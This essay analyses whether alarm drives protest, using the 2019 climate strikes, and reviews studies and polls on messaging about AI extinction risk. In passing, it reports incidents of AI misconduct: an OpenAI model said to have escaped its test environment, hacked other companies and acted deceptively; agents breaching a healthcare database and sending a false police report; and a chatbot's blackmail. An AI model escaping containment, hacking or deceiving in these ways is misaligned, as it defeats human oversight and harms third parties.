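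The best evidence about the protesters comes from two large surveys. At each protest, one researcher picked people from every part of the crowd and another handed them a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire, so that interviewers couldn't just approach whoever looked friendly. In March 2019, Wahlström and colleagues approached more than 10,000 people in 13 European cities and received 1,905 responses, with response rates between 12 and 30 percent. In September, de Moor and colleagues approached over 13,000 people in 19 cities and received 3,154 responses, with response rates from 8 percent in Mexico City to 34 percent in Helsinki.

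Because so few people responded, the samples may be unrepresentative. In Stockholm in March, 76 percent of people briefly interviewed on the spot were under 20, compared with 54 percent of those who filled in the online questionnaire. The results therefore underrepresent teenagers, at least in that city. In most countries, the September survey also left out children under 15.

De Moor and colleagues asked marchers how climate change made them feel. Worry was the most common answer, followed by frustration and anger. Marchers aged 25 or under reported more fear and anxiety than older marchers, who reported feeling more powerless. Hopelessness was the least common feeling, reported by 36 percent of the younger group and 34 percent of the older. Most in both groups (61 and 55 percent) said they did not lose hope even when things looked bleak. Protesters in March were also more worried and angry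 than hopeless.

In March, 49 percent of them also thought the demonstration would be at most somewhat effective at getting politicians to keep their promises on warming. Between March and September, hope that policies could deal with climate change fell slightly in most of the seven cities surveyed both times, while turnout rose in six of the seven. The people who joined in September may have been less hopeful to begin with, so the drop doesn't show that anyone lost hope.

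Many worried people marched, so these results are good evidence that alarm doesn't always paralyse people, but they are much weaker evidence that worry made them march.

### Why a survey of marchers can't settle it

To find out whether worry leads people to march, we need to know how worried the people who didn't march were. Suppose a town has 10,000 students, 500 of them march, and 450 of those 500 are worried about the climate. If 90 percent of the students who stayed in class are also worried, then worried and unworried students were equally likely to march, at 5 percent each. If only 40 percent of those who stayed in class are worried, then about 10.6 percent of worried students marched and 0.9 percent of the others did, so worried students were about twelve times as likely to march. A survey of only the marchers would find 90 percent worried in either case.

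Many people who did not march were surely worried about climate change. Most of the young people in the 2021 ten-country survey were very or extremely worried, but even by the highest count, fewer than 2 percent of Germans marched in September 2019.

Even a comparison with people who stayed at home would not show whether alarm led people to march or marching made them more alarmed. The marchers answered the online questions after being invited to take part, and a day among thousands of angry people can change how someone feels. Many had also cared about the issue for a long time. Most of the people who marched in Stockholm in March were already involved in it in some way, according to Uppsala University's *New report reveals who the climate strikers are* (2019).

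The ideal data would come from a survey that began before August 2018 and followed the same teenagers through 2019. It would record how worried they were, which warnings they had seen, whether they thought protest worked, whether their friends were going to march, and whether they marched themselves. The case that alarm produced the protests would be much stronger if worry rose after students saw the warnings and if, among students with equally many friends going, those whose worry rose most were the most likely to march. It would also help to compare similar towns where the local press had covered the IPCC report very differently.

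Organisers of a future protest could run an experiment to test whether alarm increases turnout. They could randomly assign 200 schools to get an alarming invitation and another 200 to get a calm one, keep the date, place and speakers the same, and count how many students come from each group. They should randomise whole schools rather than individual students, because a student who gets the calm invitation might hear about the alarming one from a classmate. The experiment couldn't show whether alarm leads someone like Greta Thunberg to start protesting in the first place.

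### Other explanations

Students may have been following Thunberg's example more than responding to her warnings. In March, 45 percent of the school students surveyed said she had affected their decision to join the strike. In September, about 40 percent of young marchers said so, and her influence had declined in every country with comparable data except Sweden. People's own accounts of why they acted, like these, are often unreliable.

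Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021), in *The Greta Thunberg Effect*, looked for Thunberg's influence in a November 2019 survey of 1,303 American adults. People who were more familiar with her were more willing to take collective action, such as attending a protest (a correlation of 0.28). Among people of the same age and politics, those who said they were "extremely" familiar with her scored about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale of willingness than those who had never heard of her. Adjusting for general support for climate activists reduced the gap to about 0.4 points. Stronger belief in collective efficacy statistically accounted for about half of the original link.

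This fits the idea that Thunberg made people feel that ordinary citizens can achieve something together. But people who already plan to protest probably read more about famous protesters, and the survey included no one under 18. The survey also can't separate the effect of her example from the effect of her alarming words, because anyone who knew about one had probably heard the other.

Friends and classmates clearly helped bring people to the marches. Fewer than 3 percent of the school students at the March protests came alone, and about 87 percent came with a friend. A third said that someone had personally asked them to come, usually a friend or schoolmate, and 72 percent had asked someone else. A school strike suits this kind of recruitment because a whole class can decide together to walk out. Friendship explains how the protests spread, but it doesn't explain why they started in 2018,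 since teenagers had friends before then too.

Established environmental groups played a smaller part in supplying young marchers. Only about 10 percent of the school students at the March protests belonged to such a group or gave it money, compared with 35 percent of the adults. But the Australian Youth Climate Coalition, which has more than 150,000 members, helped the Castlemaine students build a website and plan a campaign, and ran workshops on how to organise a strike.

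Heat is another possible cause, because Thunberg began her strike at the end of a very hot Swedish summer with severe wildfires. It may well have influenced her and the early Swedish strikers. It less convincingly explains the strikes in Castlemaine, which began just after the southern winter. No comparable protests followed the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people.

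The school strike may have been the most important new element. Any student can refuse to go to school on a Friday, and one who does it alone is already taking part. Missing school also attracts attention, because adults have to respond. About 38 percent of the school students at the March strike had never demonstrated before, compared with an average of 10 percent at earlier demonstrations of other kinds. Part of that difference is due to age, since a 15-year-old has had little time to demonstrate. In September, the organisers explicitly asked adults to join, and the median age of the marchers rose from 21 to 28. Some of the growth between the two strikes therefore came from inviting more people.

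### An earlier period of alarm

The years from 2006 to 2009 offer a rough test of whether alarm is enough, because the public heard plenty of catastrophic warnings. Al Gore's film and the Environmental Defense Fund's train video both came out in 2006, and *Time* magazine told readers on its cover to be "very worried".

People did protest in those years. Wahlström and colleagues list Swedish demonstrations during the UN climate talks of November 2006, climate walks in December 2007 and 2008, a nationwide campaign in May 2008, and trips to Copenhagen for the December 2009 summit. Australians held annual marches called Walk Against Warming. But nothing on the scale of 2019 followed, and the marchers were older. The median age at climate protests in Brussels, Copenhagen and London in 2009 was between 32 and 48.

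The comparison has limits. By 2018 the world was warmer, teenagers had smartphones, and the IPCC had given campaigners a date, 2030, that fell within a student's early adult life. In 2009 many people could also still hope for a strong treaty in Copenhagen, which gave them less reason to march. Alarm might therefore have had an effect in 2018 that it couldn't have had ten years earlier. If so, it was not sufficient without these other conditions.

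### What the protests changed

The strikes seem to have won votes for green parties. Fabel and colleagues (2022) used mobile-phone data and records of nearly 4,000 German protests to estimate how many people took part in each area. They found that the Greens gained more where the movement was stronger. Areas with many protesters probably leaned towards the Greens already, so the researchers used several methods to allow for this. They also found signs that children had influenced their parents' views, which is plausible because most strikers were too young to vote.

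There is less evidence that the protests changed opinion among people who only heard about them, and Evensen and colleagues found no sign of such a change in Britain. These studies measure the effects of protests, not of alarm, and a calm movement of the same size might have won as many votes.

### Why the crowds shrank

The movement lost momentum soon after its peak. COVID-19 restrictions made large marches difficult from March 2020. *Protesting for the Future in Pandemic Contexts*, a study of strikers in Vienna and Berlin, describes the pandemic as dampening protest without stopping it. A climate activist with 20 years' experience also argues in The Conversation that such movements rarely last more than a few years, even when their cause remains urgent.

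Extinction Rebellion's British branch announced "We quit" at New Year 2023. Extinction Rebellion (2023) wrote that the alarm was ringing "loud and clear" but that "very little has changed". The group, known for blocking roads, smashing bank windows and spraying buildings with fake blood, said it would temporarily stop using public disruption as a main tactic and try to attract more people, including some its methods may have put off, according to CNN (2023). It would "prioritise attendance over arrest", as quoted in The New York Review of Books, and it planned a mass demonstration around Parliament that April.

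The group gave up disruption but not alarming language, so this was not an admission that alarm had failed. It also complained that emissions were still rising, but emissions are a poor measure of whether alarm mobilizes people, because a message can draw large crowds to protests without changing what governments do.

The decline doesn't show that fear wore people out either. Exhaustion may have contributed, but the pandemic and the tendency of protest movements to fade quickly could explain much of the decline without it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the 2019 marchers and see whether the most frightened dropped out first.

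### Heat, alarm and turnout in 2026

The past year provides another rough test. Germany had a very hot summer, and *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), the call by Fridays for Future's German branch for a strike that November, says that 16,000 people died. The warning was grave and close to home, yet Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"* (2026) reports that the strike drew tens of thousands of people in about 70 places, less than a tenth of the 1.4 million reported for September 2019. Böhm's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026) reports that 3,000 people came in Hamburg, fewer than in earlier years. In Austria, where a strike in October also followed record heat, the organisers counted about 10,000 people in Vienna (News.at, 2026), a third of the 2019 estimate.

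Hamburg had seen a much larger march on 18 April, before the summer. Organisers reported 15,000 people, according to *The Loud Majority* (2026), a We Don't Have Time campaign that lists large climate marches. The April march was on a Saturday and the November one on a Friday, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if heat and alarm were enough to draw large crowds, turnout should have risen over the summer.

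Stockholm did match its 2019 turnout. About 50,000 people marched there on 23 August 2026, three weeks before the Swedish election, and 280 organisations took part, including trade unions and religious groups. *Klimatmarsch i Stockholm samlar 50 000 personer* (Dahlin, 2026) attributes the turnout figure to the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, one of the organisers. We Don't Have Time says the organisers had expected 10,000, and credits the turnout to the broad coalition. It advises others to start with organisations that people already trust and to make their marches feel hopeful. This is a campaign's account of a success, and the coming election must have helped. Thunberg, an alarming voice in the 2019 protests, also spoke at the march. Still, the coalition is more likely than alarm to explain why Stockholm and Hamburg differed, since both audiences had heard years of warnings.

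### Sufficient, necessary or contributory

Alarm alone was not enough to produce the 2019 protests. People heard frightening messages in 2006 and again in 2026, but no protests of that size followed.

The protests probably required some concern among the protesters themselves, since hardly anyone skips school over a problem that doesn't worry them. Thunberg might never have started if she hadn't been frightened. It is much less clear that the marchers needed to hear frightening speeches. Many of them already cared about the climate, and no one has data that could rule out the possibility that a calmer speaker with the same idea for a strike would have drawn a similar crowd.

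Alarm probably contributed to the 2019 protests, but how much is unknown. It gave Thunberg a reason to strike and students a serious reason to join her. The simple form of the protest, their friends and an agreed date made joining easy. The number of worried people who marched is hard to reconcile with the claim that alarm can't mobilize people, but organisers can't expect to produce similar protests by making speeches more frightening.

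## What experiments on AI extinction messages have found

Researchers have tested far fewer warnings about AI extinction than about climate change. Most of the tests are small, and nearly all come from people who want the public to take the risk more seriously, so the designs deserve a close look. Apart from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms, only one of the studies below had a control group.

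### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI is advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

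The hopeful article was therefore not simply cheerful. In the terms of fear-appeal research, it paired a threat with a possible remedy, while the fearful article left the remedy out. The best article depended on the outcome:

- **Perceived risk:** The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of those who read the fearful article chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group.
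- **Support for a federal agency to regulate AI:** All three articles raised it. Average support was highest after the hopeful article.
- **Support for a six-month pause in some AI development:** The fearful article had the strongest effect.
- **Intention to read or talk more about the risks:** The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly.

The three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation, so the results don't show that hope works best. With about 300 people per group, Johanna could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more, and could have missed a modest advantage for any of the articles. The evidence is firmer that the fearful article also raised support for regulation compared with the control group. Although it offered no remedy, it did not backfire on average, which matches what Tannenbaum and colleagues found for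 health messages.

Johanna attributes the hopeful article's higher average partly to response efficacy, because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. They also found the article more credible. More frightened readers were still more likely to support regulation. Readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause, perhaps because people who hear that researchers are making progress see less need to stop. All of these links are only correlations.

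The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the findings. Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses and advises caution in interpreting the results.

### Asking the same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential threats, tested real news articles and videos. According to its *Paper Summary*, it ran ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

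Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to wipe out humanity. Afterwards, between 26 and 64 percent, depending on the item, ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. These figures count only people who moved in the expected direction, and some of them could have changed their answers at random. The average estimate is a better measure, because random rises and falls would mostly cancel out.

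The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the content and how much came from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so viewers may have responded more to a famous speaker than to the format.

A smaller pilot by Noah Wilson had the same weakness. Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk, then asked whether the text had changed their minds. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned. Wilson concludes that it is very feasible to shift public opinion this way, but people who have just read a text may say out of politeness that it affected them.

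A story about humans gradually losing control of AI did best, and an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 25 people per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.8 or more.

### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer message. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

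About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer.

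People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row describes two people who lowered their estimates, so it is not evidence that experts in general find the argument unconvincing. The pattern in the other rows is plausible because people who have heard an argument many times have already taken it into account.

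The audience was already unusually concerned about extinction from AI. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The audience's median estimate of the risk was 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction from AI are probably more open to its message than people who don't.

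Self-selection also affected who answered afterwards. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete a matching second one, and those who were unimpressed may have been the most likely to drop out. Kestin and Soares also note that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. An organiser with more applicants than seats could avoid most of these problems by holding a lottery for seats and surveying both winners and losers a month later.

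### Choosing the best and worst of 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. Their main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, run by the Seismic Foundation and its partners. The survey tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

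The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. Each person saw each message about three times. A message got a positive score if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, and extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

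The method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them excellent, but it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 14 percent after a message about jobs, and 12 percent after one about extinction. If people judge correctly what moves them, they will pick the extinction message as the worse of the two, even though it would raise the number of signatures by a fifth. They would make the same choice if the figures were 10 percent for jobs and 8 percent for extinction, although the jobs message would then have no effect and the extinction message would reduce signatures.

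People may also judge wrongly, and the survey gave nobody a chance to sign anything. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

The theme scores also depend on which three messages represented each theme. One very low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The extinction theme might also have scored higher or lower with three other messages.

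Even an accurate ranking of messages wouldn't settle which one to use, because someone who signs a petition about jobs may want retraining grants, which don't reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release. They acknowledge that campaigns could instead achieve only something like age limits for chatbots.

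### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They take the first reason from terror management theory, and suggest that most people will notice a phrase like "everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

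The research on fear appeals gives this explanation little support, since messages that mentioned death still had a small positive effect on average. The ranking of the 18 messages doesn't fit it well either, because the theme of weapons of mass destruction beat two much less deadly ones. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to intense public interest in teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. This shows that a story about death can hold people's attention, though it doesn't contradict the theory, which is mainly about people's own deaths. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

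Events have also weakened their claim that the public ignores the subject. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Millions of people evidently paid attention, though viewing a post takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

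The third reason, that the danger seems remote from anything people know, has more support. The best evidence comes from dial tests that the research firm Engagious ran in focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they responded to each part.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script used in the first round was fairly convincing to liberals but did not convince conservatives. It said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of it. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most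 participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future catastrophes no longer seemed implausible to them.

In the second version of the script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The incident may therefore not account for all of the improvement, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely. Still, the result makes sense, because listeners can judge an incident for themselves. To believe an executive's warning, they have to trust the executive, and some will suspect a sales pitch.

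The groups also supported six specific policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these policies better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. These are doubts about response efficacy, and a more frightening script would not resolve them.

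### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied efficacy separately from the rest of the message, and none recorded whether anyone acted. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about the threat, a bill that could reduce it, both, or neither, and then let them send a message to their representative. To detect a difference between 10 percent of one group sending a message and 13 percent of another, researchers would need about 1,800 people per group by Lehr's rule, or 7,200 in all.

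Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for a preregistered survey experiment on AI and automation. The experiment covered the economy and politics, not extinction.

### How many people are concerned

Poll results on AI extinction vary widely with the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers another poll from that month. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in early summer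 thought extinction from AI was likely.

The gap between 73 and 27 percent is smaller than it looks, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may be very concerned about it but would not call it likely. The later poll also came after Coxon's resignation. People's answers may also not be very firm. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov poll for Yahoo under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can believe both, for example if they expect humans to misuse a limited AI, but many respondents had probably not thought the matter through.

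The trend is clearer in polls that repeat the same question, and it differs by politics. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This political divide emerged during three years of warnings, but the polls can't show whether the warnings caused it.

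Coxon's post may not have changed opinion much outside the question of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Support for action was already broad. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

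Few people treat the issue as a priority, however. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2 percent did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else, a difference that rounding could explain. Whether voters thought extinction likely seems to have had almost no bearing on whether they made AI a priority.

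The poll doesn't show why. Some voters may think extinction is far off, and others may think they can't prevent it. In an earlier survey, people who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority most often said that other problems matter more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. They often mentioned climate change.

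By October 2026, Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026). But when Gallup asked voters that month what mattered most in the midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

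## Which climate findings carry over to AI extinction risk

There is so little direct evidence that anyone writing a warning about AI extinction has to rely partly on research on climate messages. A climate finding applies to AI only if AI shares the feature that the finding depends on. The table compares the two cases on six features.

| Feature | Climate change | AI extinction | What happens to the climate finding |
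|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone seen the harm? | Yes, in floods, fires and heatwaves | No, only much smaller incidents | Advice on pictures and local impacts weakens |
| Do experts agree? | Almost all agree that humans cause warming | They disagree widely about the odds | The "97 percent of scientists" message fails |
| Does private action help? | Very little | Hardly at all | The advice to stress collective efficacy carries over |
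| Does the harm come by degrees? | Yes | Mostly no | "Every fraction of a degree counts" fails |
| How soon is it expected? | It has begun, and will get worse over decades | Possibly within years, though forecasts differ | The advice to stress susceptibility carries over |
| Who gives the warning? | Mostly scientists and campaigners | Also the companies that build AI | Climate research offers little guidance |

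### Where the two dangers differ

In the 63-country study, the message that increased belief in climate change the most described recent disasters in the reader's own region. AI has never caused an extinction, so messages about that risk have no past example to describe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear campaigners had an advantage here. They think the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear weapons because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered firebombed cities.

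AI campaigners can now point to incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, describes AI agents getting into an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. But while a flood is an example of the harm more warming will bring, these incidents don't resemble extinction, so a writer who uses one still has to explain how it could lead to extinction.

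The expert consensus message doesn't carry over to AI because it would be false. A list of eminent people who signed a warning about AI doesn't show what share of experts agree, as surveys of climate scientists can, because it leaves out those who declined to sign. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at a median of only 5 percent, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Both can be true, since a researcher may take a 5 percent risk seriously without thinking it imminent. A writer can honestly say that many leading researchers think the risk deserves urgent attention. Being unable to claim a consensus probably matters little, because the consensus message barely affected people's worry about the climate.

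Partial success also means something different for AI extinction risk. A climate campaign that falls short of its target still spares people harm from the warming it prevented, whereas a partly successful AI campaign lowers the odds of extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, which is a very good reason to act. But nobody can observe those odds falling, while anyone can look up a country's emissions, so AI campaigners have to show progress through intermediate steps, such as a law passed or a dangerous model withheld. If AI instead takes control from humans gradually, the climate advice would fit better.

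The short timescale of AI risk makes it easier to convey susceptibility. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone within ten years can see that this includes her, whereas climate writers often have to explain why a distant harm matters to the reader. But a near date also creates the same problem that climate campaigners had with "twelve years". Coxon wrote in a resignation post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, many people will remember this as a failed prediction, even though "could" made it a statement of risk.

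The largest difference is who gives the warning. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on global warming, while the heads of several AI companies say their own product could end humanity. A reader can take this as a damaging admission or as a boast about how powerful the product is. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which fits either reading. A warning from an employee who resigns should be more credible, because the employee has given something up. But Tenbarge (2026) points out in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, had reportedly been there for only a few weeks or months.

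### What a reader can do about AI

Messages about AI extinction risk have to ask for political action. Someone worried about the climate can at least fly less, but if someone worried about AI cancels a chatbot subscription, the company loses one customer and still trains its next model.

Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, thinks his task is easier than that of climate campaigners. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," he told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, whereas climate campaigners ask people to use less energy. Miller is right that most people would give up little now, though they would lose whatever benefits the next models might bring. The few companies that build the most advanced systems should also be easier to regulate than the billions of people who burn fuel. But those companies are competing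 with one another, and so are the United States and China.

A reader who doubts the remedy may doubt it at several points. Suppose she thinks a campaign has a 20 percent chance of winning a law that pauses advanced AI, companies have a 70 percent chance of obeying the law if it passes, and other countries have a 30 percent chance of following if the companies obey. The chance of all three is then 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 4 percent. A more frightening account of extinction wouldn't change any of her estimates. A convincing explanation of how inspectors could check that a rival country had also stopped might raise the last estimate to 60 percent, which would double the overall chance.

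Some warnings contain no request. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon's post proposed no legislation and named no project to shut down. She concludes that it was "more likely to create anxiety than change". The fear-appeal research supports her advice to propose a remedy more than it supports her prediction, because warnings without a remedy worked less well but didn't backfire on average.

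Campaign groups do make clear requests. PauseAI wants a moratorium on advanced systems until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked Americans to sign a demand and walk out on 20 October 2026, and offered to tell each person where to find the nearest walkout. That makes taking part easy, but showing that it will work is harder. The best-known precedent is the control of nuclear weapons, which took governments decades and remains incomplete. Campaigners can also point to politicians' responses. A week after Coxon's post, Britain's first secretary of state, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings", but did not promise a pause.

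Many readers will also doubt that politicians can get results. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. A campaign could address this doubt by naming a bill, the undecided legislators, and any who changed their minds after hearing from voters.

Campaigners also have to decide how much to ask for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so a law requiring independent safety tests is more likely to pass than a freeze. But someone who thinks tests can't detect a dangerous system will see little point in campaigning for them. The easiest request to win may not be the one that would avert the harm, and honest campaigners have to say which of the two they are making.

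### Two warnings compared

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. The table compares how the two messages handle the parts of a fear appeal.

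| | The 2023 statement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extinction | Extinction |
| Susceptibility | Implied, with no odds or date | Explicit, since "everyone" includes the reader |
| Efficacy | "Mitigating" implies that action can reduce the risk | An international ban would prevent the disaster |
| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Governments should halt development, and readers should press them to do so |

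The statement is weak as a fear appeal to the public because an ordinary reader can't make anything a global priority, but its main purpose was to make severe AI risks easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* also gives the aim of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views that people consider respectable. A short sentence with no policy attached suits that aim because people who disagree about remedies can all sign it.

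The statement did less to interest the wider public. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after its release. This is a fair reason to criticize anyone who hoped the statement would start a mass movement, but search data can't show whether it made experts and officials more willing to discuss the risk.

The book is a much more complete fear appeal. Its title is conditional, so it also implies the remedy, which is not to build the AI. The word "anyone" is its weak point. If a single company or country can doom everybody, a ban has to hold everywhere, and a reader may conclude that this is impossible. To address this, the book proposes a treaty under which governments would monitor the computer chips that advanced AI needs. Many people will see only the title, though, which states the threat but doesn't mention the treaty.

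People can also pledge on the book's website to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. This is a sensible response to the free-rider problem because those who sign don't have to worry about being one of only a few dozen marchers.

### Campaigns and protests in 2026

Campaigners have recently begun paying to reach more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that YouTube videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make such content. Another scheme pays experienced creators for eight weeks if 60 percent of their output covers AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as extinction.

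Alarming words may help these videos spread. The YouTuber Drew Spartz said that a video about a chatbot resorting to blackmail flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, then reached 10 million views. He didn't show the two titles to random halves of an audience, so something else may have caused the rise in views.

Street protests have grown since 2023, when two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, according to Miller. After Coxon's post, tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days, and in mid-September protesters took the warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction to Downing Street (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). On 21 November, about 1,000 people joined what PauseAI called its largest rally, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

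The surge in sign-ups is the best evidence so far that extinction warnings can mobilize people. But news that AI agents had hacked companies was spreading at the same time, so the warnings may not have caused the whole surge. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, and every marcher in November was a new recruit, at most one recruit in 20 marched. That share is close to the 4 percent of Dutch people who demonstrated against cruise missiles in the 1980s, but the march was still tiny compared with the climate strikes of 2019.

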